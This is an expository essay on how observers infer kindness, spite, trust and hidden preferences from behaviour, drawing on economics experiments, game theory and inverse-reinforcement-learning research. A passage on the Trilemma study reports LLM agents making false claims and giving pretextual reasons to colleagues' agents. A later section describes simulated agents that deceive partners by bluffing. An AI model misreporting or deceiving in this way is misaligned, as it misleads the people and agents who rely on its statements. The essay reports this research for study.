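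Few people resemble the average, so describing a typical offer as half generosity and half caution would be wrong for most of them. In a meta-analysis by Engel (2011) of 129 papers and more than 41,000 individual dictator games, dictators gave 28% on average, but 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything.

Another experiment supports the view that caution plays a large part in ultimatum offers. When Charness and Gneezy revealed players' family names, average dictator gifts rose from 18% to 27%, but ultimatum offers did not change. Knowing a name may make people kinder without changing which offers they expect a stranger to refuse.

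### What did the proposer expect?

We can learn about proposers as a group by comparing the two games, but to know why one particular proposer offered $4, we also need to know how he expected the responder to react. The economist Charles Manski argued in 2002 that a proposer's offer depends both on what he wants and on how likely he thinks the responder is to accept each offer, so different combinations of the two can lead to the same offer.

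Suppose a proposer can offer either $2 or $4 and is certain that the responder will accept $4. If the responder accepts an offer of x, it is worth (10 − x) + λx to the proposer, and if she refuses it is worth nothing. Here are three proposers with β = 1:

| Believed chance that $2 is accepted | Altruism level (λ) | Probability of offering $4 | Probability of giving $4 as a dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
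| 100% | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 25% | −0.57 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

An observer cannot distinguish three proposers by their ultimatum offers if, for each of them, offering $4 is worth 2 points more than offering $2. The first is extremely generous and thinks the responder would accept anything. The second is selfish and expects half of all responders to refuse $2. The third would pay to make the responder worse off, but offers $4 because he is so afraid of a refusal.

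An observer who has no information about proposers' beliefs has to make an assumption about them. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, which here means that proposers know how often responders accept each offer. If responders actually accept $2 half the time, an observer who makes this assumption will infer that all three proposers have a λ of zero. She will be right about the second but miss the generosity of the first and the spite of the third.

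Manski's remedy was to ask people what they expect. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) did this with a large representative sample of the Dutch population. Proposers made an offer and stated how likely they thought responders were to accept various offers. The researchers then estimated how much people disliked unequal outcomes, once using the stated probabilities and once assuming rational expectations. The model with the stated probabilities predicted choices much better, including choices it had not been fitted to.

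That is good evidence that the proposers often acted on mistaken expectations. It doesn't prove that people report their beliefs accurately. A proposer who wants to seem hard-headed might claim he made a generous offer only because he feared a refusal.

### Kindness, trust and repayment

The same difficulty affects experiments on trust. In the *investment game*, two players start with $10 each. The first can send any part of hers to the second, and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. The second player then decides how much to return. Sending money looks like trust and returning it looks like gratitude, but a first player might send money simply because she likes a stranger having three times what she gives up. Cox (2004) pointed out in *How to identify trust and reciprocity* that many earlier studies had implicitly assumed players had no such motives.

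To solve this, Cox ran three games. The first was the ordinary investment game. In the second, the second player couldn't return anything, so trust gave the first player no reason to send money. In the third, the first player couldn't send anything. Cox gave the second players money to match what those in the first game had received, so nothing they handed over could be repayment for a kindness.

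First players sent an average of $5.97 in the investment game and $3.63 when they could get nothing back. The difference of $2.34, or 39% of the money sent, is Cox's measure of trust. Second players returned $4.94 in the investment game and handed over $2.06 when they had no favour to repay. The difference of $2.88, or 58% of the money returned, measures reciprocity. An observer who treated all the money sent as a sign of trust would have overestimated trust by a factor of about two and a half.

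Individual choices varied widely. EconPort, an online handbook of economic experiments, reports that 13 of the 32 first players in the investment game sent all $10 and six sent nothing. When the second player could not return any money, 19 of 30 first players still sent something. Under the formula for effective reward, sending money with no possible return makes sense only if the sender's λ is above a third, because the other player gets $3 for each $1 the sender gives up. That is well above the 0.11 implied by Stanley and colleagues' estimate of how people weigh a stranger's payoff.

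λ may depend on the game, as a related experiment by Cox and Deck also suggests. The first player could either end the game or let the second player divide a larger sum. EconPort reports that 17 of 30 first players let the game continue, and 13 of the 17 second players then left them with nothing. In a control version that removed the second player's decision, only two of 30 first players chose to continue. Nearly all of the apparent generosity in this game was therefore trust, but an observer relying on the investment game would have attributed more than half of it to kindness.

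Cox's method gives the split for a group, since different people played each game. In *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, Ashraf and colleagues (2006) had the same people in Russia, South Africa and the United States play both investment and dictator games, and asked them how much they expected to get back. These expectations explained most of the variation in how much people sent, and unconditional kindness explained some of it. Kindness mattered more than reciprocity in how much people returned. These results can be consistent with Cox's, because kindness could explain much of what the average person sends while differences in expectations explain why one person sends more than another.

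Cox's subjects were students, with only about thirty pairs in each game, so the exact percentages deserve less confidence than the method. Drucker, Horn and colleagues, in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, describe their online version with American participants as the first attempt to replicate his results outside a university. The method also assumes that the motives add up, so that kindness is worth the same $3.63 whether or not the other player can return the favour.

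### What if people could take money instead?

Most people give a stranger at least a little in dictator games, but this may not show generosity, because the usual dictator can only give or do nothing. In an early version by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, the only choices were to split $20 equally or to keep $18, and three-quarters of the students chose the equal split. When later dictators could choose any amount, most gave much less than half.

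The economist John List (2007) changed the options differently, by letting some dictators take money as well as give it. Both players started with some money, and the dictator had an extra $5 to give from. When dictators could only give, 71% gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, 35% gave something, and when they could take up to $5, only 10% did.

Many dictators stopped giving money once they could also take it, which is difficult to explain with any fixed level of altruism. A selfish dictator who used to give nothing should start taking. But someone who gave $1 because he preferred that to keeping everything could still do so, and his reasons for preferring it should not have changed. One explanation is that dictators didn't want to be as selfish as the game allowed. Giving nothing is the meanest choice in the usual game, but when a dictator could have taken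 $5, leaving the other player's money alone already looks decent.

An observer who had seen only the usual game would have concluded that seven dictators in ten wanted the other player to have more money. Many of them seem instead to have wanted to avoid choosing the most selfish option available. One dictator in ten still gave when he could have taken $5, so List's results don't rule out real generosity. But they suggest that a λ estimated from one set of options may poorly predict what someone will choose from another.

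### Paying to destroy someone else's money

Experiments on spite have the opposite bias, because they typically let people either harm others or do nothing. Zizzo and Oswald (2001) gave subjects different amounts of money, partly through a betting stage and partly through arbitrary gifts to some of them. Subjects could then anonymously destroy other people's money, paying between 2 and 25 cents of their own for each dollar destroyed. A purely selfish person would destroy nothing, but most subjects destroyed some of the others' money.

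The price people paid to destroy someone else's money sets a minimum on how spiteful they must have been. Paying 2 cents to destroy a dollar makes sense for anyone with a λ below −0.02, which could be little more than mischief, while paying 25 cents requires a λ below −0.25. Raising the price reduced the destruction by less than we would expect if people had only wanted cheap amusement, so some of them apparently did want to harm the other person.

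Their targets suggest a more specific motive than general ill will. Richer subjects lost more, and people seemed to care whether others deserved what they had. Someone who destroys a lucky winner's money may object to undeserved wealth and have nothing against strangers in general. The same person might give money to an unlucky player. Under a model with only λ, the first act would count as spite and the second as kindness, although both could come from the same dislike of unfair outcomes.

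## How does one misreading spread to other judgements and other agents?

An observer who misjudges Ada may also misjudge people who have never met her, because what observers learn from one person's acts affects how they interpret the next person's. If the observer also acts on the mistake, she may provoke the hostility she thought she saw. Where everyone watches everyone else, one mistake can damage the reputations of people who had no part in it.

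### From Ada to Cara

Ada's push depends only on the product λ · r_B, so it is as consistent with a kind Ada and a good flower as with a hostile Ada and a bad one. An observer who has already decided whether Ada is kind or hostile will therefore infer from the push whether the flower is good or bad.

Suppose the observer has heard that Ada is spiteful, and assigns 90% probability to λ = −1 and 10% to λ = 1. The observer doesn't know whether the flower is good for Ben, but assumes that Ada does. As before, the push costs 1 and β is 1.

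| Ada | Flower | Before the push | Chance that Ada pushes | After the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Bad for Ben | 45% | 0.73 | 84.5% |
| Hostile | Good for Ben | 45% | 0.05 | 5.5% |
| Kind | Good for Ben | 5% | 0.73 | 9.4% |
| Kind | Bad for Ben | 5% | 0.05 | 0.6% |

The observer is still 90% sure that Ada is hostile, and is now also 85% sure that the flower is bad for Ben, although she has only seen Ada clear his way to it.

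Now Cara brings Ben a bunch of the same flowers, which takes her 1 unit of time and trouble. The observer has no opinion of Cara, so she gives kindness and hostility a 50% chance each. But she thinks the flowers are probably bad for Ben and assumes that Cara knows this, so by Bayes' rule she becomes 81% sure that Cara is hostile. If Cara brings more flowers the next day, the figure rises to 85%. If a stranger who dislikes Ben goes to the same trouble to pull the flowers up, the observer will be 81% sure that the stranger is kind.

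A second observer, who had heard that Ada was kind and was 90% sure of it, would put the chance that Cara is hostile at 19% after seeing the same push and first bunch of flowers. Both observers calculated correctly. Someone with a hostile attribution bias could reach the first observer's estimates without hearing any rumour, and an assistant that used those estimates to look after Ben would throw his flowers away.

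An observer can correct the misreading by watching Ben make a choice that affects nobody else. Nobody's altruism level affects that choice, so it is evidence about r_B alone. If picking the flower carries no penalty, Ben picks it 88% of the time when it is worth +2 to him and 12% of the time when it is worth −2.

| The observer's belief | At the start | After Ada's push and Cara's first gift | Ben picks the flower once | Twice | Three times |
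|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flower is bad for Ben | 50% | 85% | 44% | 9% | 1% |
| Cara is hostile | 50% | 81% | 44% | 14% | 7% |
| Ada is hostile | 90% | 90% | 64% | 43% | 38% |

Suspicion of Cara fades faster than suspicion of Ada because it came entirely from the flower, while suspicion of Ada began with the rumour. But now that the observer has watched Ben, Ada's acts count as evidence. If she pushes the boulder a second time, the chance that she is hostile falls from 38% to 6%. Before the observer watched Ben, any number of pushes would have left it at 90%.

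Villin and Dimitrakakis find a similar dependence in Markov games. Unless an agent is indifferent to others, an observer can't fully determine its intrinsic reward without also determining theirs. Watching Ben alone can also mislead an observer, because his behaviour shows only what he expects from the flower. If the rash takes a day to appear, he may pick the flower happily the first time.

### Two players who copy each other

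This observer only watched, so better evidence could still correct her misreading. If she had retaliated against Ada, she would have changed what Ada did next.

The *prisoner's dilemma* is a simple game for studying this. Ada and Ben each choose, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. They play many rounds, and both use *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. If neither makes a mistake, they cooperate in every round and get 3 points each time.

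Suppose Ada once mistakes Ben's cooperation for a defection. She defects in the next round, and Ben copies her in the round after that, when Ada has already gone back to cooperating. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011) call this a trap, because the two take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake is as likely to leave both of them defecting as it is to restore cooperation.

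We can work out the long-run average by tracing a move back through the earlier rounds. Ada's move in round 100 copies Ben's in round 99, which copies Ada's in round 98, and so on back to the first round, when both cooperated. Each error along the way switches the move between cooperation and defection, so Ada cooperates if the number of errors is even. Over a long enough chain, odd and even numbers of errors are equally likely, so she cooperates half the time.

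The same is true of Ben. His move in round 100 depends on Ada's in round 99, which depends on his own in round 98, and so on back. This chain has no moves in common with the one behind Ada's move in round 100, so their moves in that round are independent. Each of the four outcomes therefore occurs a quarter of the time, and a player's average is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25. Making errors rarer only delays this. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the first stretch of cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average, but the long-run average is still 2.25.

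Neither person has ever meant to start a fight, but each defects half the time, so an observer who counted moves might conclude that they care little about each other.

Now suppose that each player forgives one defection in three and cooperates anyway. With errors in 1% of moves, a player cooperates 99% of the time after a cooperation and about 33.7% of the time after a defection. If c is the long-run share of moves that are cooperative, then

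c = 0.99c + 0.337(1 − c)

which gives c = 0.97. Both players cooperate in 94% of rounds, and the average rises to 2.97.

With these payoffs, forgiving more than about one defection in three would also let the other player gain, on average, from an occasional deliberate defection. If Ben defects once on purpose and then returns to cooperating, he gains 2 points immediately. In the next round Ada retaliates with probability two-thirds, which would lose him 3 points, so his expected loss is also 2. Frozen Evolution, a website on evolutionary biology, gives a similar figure of 30% for "generous tit-for-tat", which it credits to work by Nowak and Sigmund in 1992.

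Forgiving strategies don't always win, however. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studied simple strategies for players who take turns and sometimes make errors. The populations settled into a small number of stable states. In one, most players used the Forgiver strategy, which punishes a defection once and then tries to cooperate again. Two other stable states were uncooperative, with everyone either always defecting or never forgiving a defection.

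Errors also damage cooperation between real people. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar give the example of an email that goes unanswered because the network is down. They found in experiments that such accidents reduced people's cooperation with a partner who played strict tit-for-tat, and they recommend generosity as the remedy.

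### Arming in self-defence

Unlike tit-for-tat players, who respond only to the last move, governments also form beliefs about why a rival acted, and those beliefs can make a quarrel harder to end. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how this happens in what he called the *spiral model*.

One country feels unsafe and buys weapons. Its leaders want them only for defence and assume that their neighbour knows this. The neighbour sees weapons that could be used against it and buys some of its own. The first country's leaders are sure that nobody has reason to fear them, so they conclude that the neighbour is an aggressor and buy more. Each purchase then looks to the other side like proof of hostile intentions.

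The leaders mistakenly leave their own behaviour out of their model of the neighbour. Suppose an aggressive neighbour would expand its army in 90% of years. A peaceful one would do so in 30% of years if left alone, but in 80% of years if it saw the first country arming. The leaders are at first 20% sure that their neighbour is aggressive. They arm every year and see the neighbour arm for three years in a row. If they compare 90% with 30%, they end up 87% sure that it is aggressive. They should compare 90% with 80%, which would make them only 26% sure.

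Supporters of *deterrence* draw the opposite lesson from an arms build-up. They think wars start when an aggressor doubts that others have the strength or the will to resist. A concession then encourages the aggressor to demand more, so they think the safe response to a neighbour's new weapons is to match them. They point to the 1930s, when concessions failed to satisfy Hitler, while the spiral model's supporters point to the years before 1914.

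Jervis thought that much of the argument between the two camps was about what a particular rival wants. Threats make a frightened rival more dangerous, and concessions do the same to an aggressive one. A rival's arms build-up doesn't show which kind it is, because both kinds arm when their neighbour does.

The leaders could learn more by not arming for a year. In the example, an aggressive neighbour would still arm with probability 0.9, but a peaceful one with probability only 0.3. Deterrence theorists would object that this is dangerous, since a country that has guessed wrong will be weaker when it is attacked. Smaller acts of restraint are less risky but also less informative. In a 1978 article on the security dilemma, Jervis pointed to another source of evidence, the kind of weapons a country buys. Where defensive and offensive weapons differ, a country that only wants to be safe can build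 border fortifications, which are little use to an invader.

### Was the refusal selfish or deserved?

Both sides in an arms race know that they are in a quarrel, but in a larger group, people also judge those who have never done anything to them. This can support cooperation through *indirect reciprocity*, in which people help those with a good reputation and earn one by helping.

Researchers study indirect reciprocity with a *donation game*. In each round, a donor decides whether to give up something small so that someone else gets a larger benefit, and observers judge the donor. The simplest rule is that helping is good and refusing is bad. But then anyone who refuses to help a cheat loses their good reputation, so nobody has a reason to punish cheats. A better rule has to distinguish selfish refusals from justified ones, so observers must consider who was refused.

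Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all the rules that label people good or bad based on the donor's act and the reputations of both donor and recipient. They found eight, now known as the "leading eight", that could keep cooperation stable. Their result assumed that everyone always agrees about everyone's reputation.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) dropped that assumption in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. In their simulations, each player keeps a private list of who is good and who is bad. Bystanders see 90% of interactions, and 5% of the time they mistake help for a refusal or a refusal for help.

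One agent's mistake can spread to other agents' judgements, even when they all apply the same rule and no one else misperceives anything. Suppose Ada wrongly thinks she saw Cara refuse to help someone. When Cara next needs help, Ada refuses, believing that Cara deserves it. Ben still thinks well of Cara, so he thinks less of Ada for refusing. When Ben later refuses to help Ada, anyone who missed Ada's refusal and still thinks well of her will think less of Ben too.

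One of the eight rules, *stern judging*, is especially vulnerable. Observers who use it judge a donor good for helping a good person or refusing to help a bad one, and bad otherwise. Two observers who disagree about the recipient will therefore disagree about the donor, whatever the donor does. With a 5% error rate, there is a 9.5% chance that exactly one of two observers misreads an act. If they see every act and agree about everyone at the start, they will disagree about 9.5% of people after one round of judgements, 17% after two and 44% after ten. The figure approaches 50% because each judgement copies an earlier one and errors reverse some of the copies, which is also why tit-for-tat players end up cooperating half the time. In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, players who used stern judging ended up assigning reputations at random.

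Four of the eight rules, including stern judging, gave players who never help anyone a good reputation between 31% and 50% of the time. Under all four, a player with a bad reputation earns a good one by refusing to help another player with a bad reputation, so a group of players who never help can improve their reputations by refusing each other.

Hilbe and colleagues then tested each of the eight rules by letting players choose between that rule, always helping and never helping. Players copied whoever was doing well, and a successful donation was worth five times what the donor gave up. Players used each of those four rules less than 1% of the time. They used two others 30% and 24% of the time. They used another 50% of the time, but it led them to consider everyone bad and help nobody. Only *consistent standing* did well, with players using it 89% of the time. It is milder than stern judging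 in that two people with bad reputations are supposed to help each other. Even with this rule, the rate of cooperation rarely rose above 65%. Players always recovered from a single disagreement, but they could recover so slowly that new errors occurred first.

The simulated agents never talk to each other, and people in real communities are unlikely to judge each other by a single fixed rule. The results support the limited claim that sharing a moral code isn't enough to keep people cooperating if they see different things and never discuss what they saw.

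### Why forgiveness works less well in a crowd

Forgiveness helped two tit-for-tat players recover, so it seems an obvious remedy here too. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) tested two forms of it in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*. In one, players sometimes gave a good reputation to someone who deserved a bad one under their rule. In the other, they sometimes helped a person they considered bad.

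Under the first of the leading-eight rules, with 5% errors and no generosity, players who shared the rule considered each other bad 11.6% of the time. That is more than twice the error rate, because early disagreements caused later ones. When players also judged as good 5% of the acts they would otherwise have condemned, the figure rose to 12.5%. They also thought well of people who never helped 13.9% of the time, up from 7.5%.

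The generous verdicts did harm because the players didn't coordinate them. If Ada thinks well of a cheat and Ben doesn't, Ben will refuse to help the cheat, and Ada will then think badly of Ben. Forgiveness that would end a quarrel between two players therefore creates another disagreement in a group when only some members forgive. Helping players they considered bad did less damage and sometimes improved matters slightly, reducing the 11.6% to 10.9%. Neither form of generosity produced high rates of cooperation when errors were common.

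Keeping a more detailed record worked better. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), observers give each person a score, for example from −5 to 5. A good act adds one point, a bad act takes one away, and anyone with a score of zero or more counts as good. If Ben gives Ada a score of 3 and then misreads one of her good acts as bad, her score drops to 2 and he still helps her. With a simple label of good or bad, the same mistake would have made him treat her as bad. With scores, four of the eight rules kept cooperation well above 75% even with 10% errors. The model assumes that everyone uses the same scale and threshold, so it leaves out disagreements about how much bad behaviour to tolerate.

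People can also talk to each other. Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment in which gossip strongly changed people's beliefs, and their later behaviour accordingly, even though they had all witnessed the same events. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) examines how opinions can be brought into agreement. Agreement prevents the chain of condemnations, because nobody thinks worse of Ada for refusing someone whom everyone considers bad, but the shared opinion can still be false. In the earlier models with public reputations, a single observer reported each act to the whole group, so if she misread it, everyone shared her mistake. People would then refuse to help Cara, all feeling justified, until she had a chance to redeem herself.

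### AI agents that doubt their colleagues

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulate a company where four employees leave personal AI agents to divide up two tasks. Alice's agent learns from private messages that Alice refuses to work with Bob because he has repeatedly harassed her, and Carol's agent learns the same about Carol. One of the two women has to work with him. The agents must not reveal private matters, but Dan's agent, which chairs the discussion, keeps asking for reasons. An agent trying to protect its employee is therefore under pressure to make excuses that the others have good reason to doubt.

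Taraz and colleagues measured how often agents doubted each other in 82 runs where the agents had strict instructions about confidentiality. A separate language model read each agent's reasoning, messages and notes to its employee, and listed each point where the agent came to believe that another agent wasn't being truthful. It found 187 such doubts in 60 of the runs, and another 26 that agents raised and then dismissed. About half of the 187 were about misreporting what someone had said or agreed.

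Agents expressed 62% of these doubts publicly and shared another 18% only with their own employee. The remaining 20% had no visible effect. In one run, Carol's agent decided that Alice's agent was exaggerating a scheduling problem, so it listed the times when Alice was free and asked her to switch tasks.

These figures don't show how often the agents misread each other. The language model that counted the doubts recorded what each agent believed, but had no information about which of the doubted statements were false. Many of those statements probably were false. Among 140 of Alice's and Carol's agents under the same strict instructions, 28% made false claims and another 41% gave a true consideration as if it were their real reason. But Taraz and colleagues didn't match the doubts to the false claims, so we can't tell how many doubts were justified. They also didn't trace whether one agent's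 mistaken doubt led to others.

The agents also guessed at motives that nobody had mentioned. In 62 of the 82 runs, Alice's or Carol's agent considered whether the other woman was also avoiding Bob, usually by reasoning from its own employee's secret. In a run from the main experiment, where the confidentiality instructions were milder, this guess led Alice's agent to stop pressing Carol to work with Bob and to suggest that they take the problem to their manager together. The guess was correct because the experimenters had given both women the same reason to avoid him. An agent that assumed colleagues shared its employee's motives would do worse in an office where motives differed.

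Bob's agent is a clearer case of a misreading that reached someone else, because the experimenters had decided in advance why the women were refusing. In one run of the main experiment, the agent considered whether both women were avoiding Bob, but dropped the idea after finding that his past messages with them were friendly. It then told Bob that neither had named him as a reason, so the problem must be the task and not the partner. The friendly messages were weak evidence, because both women had shared their reasons only with other colleagues.

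## What does behaviour show when the actor knows it is being interpreted?

The two women had sent Bob himself the messages that misled his agent, and people often adjust their behaviour to suit whoever will see it. Suppose Ruth learns that the observer in her kitchen will act on what she observes. Ruth has a reason to make her preference obvious if the observer is a friend who will stock the cupboard, but a reason to hide it if the observer sells coffee and sets the price.

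In both cases, the observer's beliefs are part of the situation that Ruth's act leads to, so the long-run value of making coffee includes whatever the observer does after seeing it. Bayes' rule still applies, but the observer has to work out how likely Ruth is to make coffee given that she has thought about how it will look. Otherwise, the observer will conclude that Ruth likes coffee when she made it to teach or mislead.

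### Teaching by example

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot should learn what she wants without coming to want it for itself. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to get coffee for her.

In one example, a person needs paperclips and staples. She makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so with nobody watching she would make two staples. If she did that in front of the robot, it would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own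 two items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

The same reasoning applies whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92 to her (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth as much as 51 of each kind. A robot that assumes she makes whatever she likes best will see one of each and infer that she values the two equally. That is usually slightly wrong, but the robot still makes what she wants.

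Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that when a robot assumes a person is doing what would be best in isolation, the person can sometimes do better by acting differently. IRL normally makes this assumption, which can therefore give people a reason to violate it.

They also simulated people guiding a robot around a grid, with 500 different reward functions. When a person simply maximised her reward, she went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. If she chose her route to teach, she visited other good spots too, and the robot lost less reward when it later acted alone. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a faster way to solve such games. In the larger games this made solvable, the person's best policy was again to teach,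 and the robot did better for her when it interpreted her behaviour as teaching.

### Which mistake about a teacher costs more?

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a *literal* person, who just pursues her goal, with a *pedagogic* one, who chooses her actions partly to inform the robot. Real people don't say whether they are teaching, so the robot can be wrong whichever kind of person it assumes.

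Suppose a robot needs to know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts at 50% and sees someone take the pavement. It lowers the chance that grass is allowed to one third if it assumes she is literal, and to zero if it assumes she is teaching. If she was only walking home, assuming she was teaching makes the robot rule out something that may well be true.

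Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where the person and the robot have the same payoff, the pair never does better when the robot wrongly expects teaching than when it wrongly expects literal behaviour. The proof starts with a person who teaches and a robot that expects literal behaviour. If the person stops teaching, the pair can't do better, because teaching is by definition at least as good as literal behaviour with this robot. If the robot then starts to expect teaching, which is now a mistake, the pair can't do better either, because the robot was already responding to literal behaviour as well as possible.

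This was tested on data from an earlier experiment with 60 participants. Each person walked across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants were paid only for their own points. The rest knew that someone else would learn from their route and that they themselves would also be paid for the learner's points. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

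As the proof predicts, a pedagogic robot, which assumes people are teaching it, did significantly worse with literal people than a literal robot did with teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one when people were trying to teach, although that difference could be due to chance. One reason is that people taught in different ways or not at all. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead.

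Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers better didn't improve its guesses about their rewards. Likewise, with the 99 days of boring work, the model that predicted best inferred the wrong goal.

### Hiding a preference from a seller

The proof about teachers doesn't apply when the actor and the observer want different things. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer who has something to lose by being understood. She first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, and her reward is what the fruit is worth to her minus the distance. A seller watches, then sets a price for each fruit, and she buys one of them. Her values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

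Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values them at 0.5 and 9.5. The simplest buyer ignores the seller. She walks to the orange and gains 0.5, since she would lose 0.5 by walking to the apple. The simplest seller uses ordinary IRL to infer that an orange is worth at least 9 to her. He charges about 9 for the next one, so she gains about 0.5 more.

The next buyer predicts what this seller will do. She takes the apple, which leaves her 1 point worse off than the orange would. The seller can now infer only that an apple is worth at least 1 to her, so he charges about 5 for each fruit. She buys the orange for 5 and gains 4.5. Her bluff cost 1 point and saved her about 4. (These figures are approximate and leave out the noise in the buyer's choices.)

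She also bluffs in a less obvious way. When the apple is 7 steps away, the simplest buyer walks to it if it is worth more than 7 to her. The bluffing buyer walks to it only if it is worth more than about 7.5. If it is worth 7.2, she takes the orange, so the seller underestimates how much she likes apples and offers them at a discount.

A more sophisticated seller expects these bluffs. When the apple is very close, every bluffing buyer takes it whatever she prefers, so he ignores her choice and charges the same for both fruits. When the apple is further away than the orange, he treats choosing it as strong evidence that she likes apples, because a buyer with only a mild preference for apples would have taken the orange to hide it.

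The last buyer in the series knows that the seller is skeptical, but this hardly helps her. If she stopped bluffing and took the distant orange, he would charge her a high price for oranges. She therefore behaves much like the previous buyer and finds small new tricks only when the fruits are at similar distances.

Alon and colleagues used three measures of information. The first is the *mutual information* between the buyer's preferences and her choice, which is how much an ideal observer could learn about her preferences from the choice. If buyers chose perfectly and both fruits were 5 steps away, an honest choice would carry 1 bit, enough to rule out half the possibilities. With the apple 1 step away, it would carry 0.47 bits, because most buyers would take the apple anyway. Once every buyer takes the nearby apple as a bluff, the choice carries no information.

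The second measure is how much the seller's beliefs change after he sees the buyer's choice. The trusting seller learned something from every choice, while the skeptical one learned less, and nothing when one fruit was close. The third measure is the gap between how the seller thinks the buyer behaves and how she actually behaves. This gap was large when the trusting seller faced a bluffing buyer and much smaller when the skeptical seller faced the buyer one level above him.

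The first bluff therefore removed most of the information. The skeptical seller was no longer fooled but couldn't recover what was lost. The final buyer concealed slightly more in some settings and slightly less in others. The bluff is manipulation without ill will, since the buyer only wants fruit at a good price.

### When suspicion goes too far

Skepticism also has drawbacks. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) simulated a 12-round ultimatum game in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, with senders and receivers who reasoned to different depths. The simplest sender starts by offering nothing. He offers more after a refusal and less after an acceptance, so a receiver who recognises him can push his offers up by refusing. Another sender makes random offers, so refusing them does not raise later ones.

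A cunning sender pretends to make offers at random. He opens with an offer of between 10% and 40% of the money, which the simplest sender would never do. The receiver concludes that his offers are random and that refusing them is pointless, and from then on the sender offers the minimum. A more sophisticated receiver recognises the deception and refuses low offers to make him think she is hard to please.

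This sophisticated receiver misreads the simplest sender. She expects a schemer, who would open with a generous offer. When this sender opens by offering nothing, she decides that his offers must be random and accepts most of them. He raises his offers only after a refusal, so they stay low, and by accepting them she never sees the evidence that would correct her. She is also slower to recognise senders who really are random, taking five rounds on average instead of two.

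Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar process may contribute to paranoia, but their receiver ends up passive, which is odd for a paranoid person. Her mistake also depends on never considering that a sender might be simple, just as the observer of Ruth and Colin's coffee never considered that Ruth might be kind. If she gave that possibility a small prior probability, she should recognise a simple sender within a few rounds.

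Outside simulations, the opposite error, believing a deceiver, may be more common. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* reviews Truth-Default Theory, which holds that people assume others are telling the truth. Research also finds that people are generally poor at detecting deception.

An observer may be able to protect herself without working out what the other person intends. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) gave simple agents an alarm that goes off when a partner's behaviour doesn't fit any type they know. The agents then stop relying on their beliefs about the partner and act defensively, for instance by quitting the game even when this lowers their own payoff. In two games, this led to fairer outcomes and less exploitation. Alon and colleagues also warn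 that an alarm that is too sensitive will signal deception where there is none.

### Choices that could mean anything

The seller knew why the buyer wanted to hide her preferences, but most observers don't know what people want to keep private. In *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014) ask what such observers can still learn. In their example, Alice chooses among political blogs while somebody watches. She cares both which blog she reads and what her choice reveals, since the watcher will infer that she prefers that blog to the others available.

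They prove that any set of choices is compatible with any ranking of the blogs, even under two assumptions about her preferences. The first is that she always prefers to reveal less. The second is that she has a stable ranking of the blogs, which would decide her choice if every option revealed the same thing.

Suppose Alice picks blog B when she can have A or B, but picks A when the menu also includes C. Ordinary revealed preference theory treats these choices as contradictory, but a concern for privacy can explain them. She might like A best but hate to reveal that she prefers it to B. Choosing B from the longer menu would reveal that she prefers B to both A and C, and she may hate revealing those two preferences even more. She could just as well like B best and have different things to hide, so her choices don't show which blog she prefers. Assuming that she prefers to reveal less doesn't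 help, because every option on a given menu reveals the same number of comparisons. Her choices remain ambiguous even if she thinks the watcher knows that she cares about privacy.

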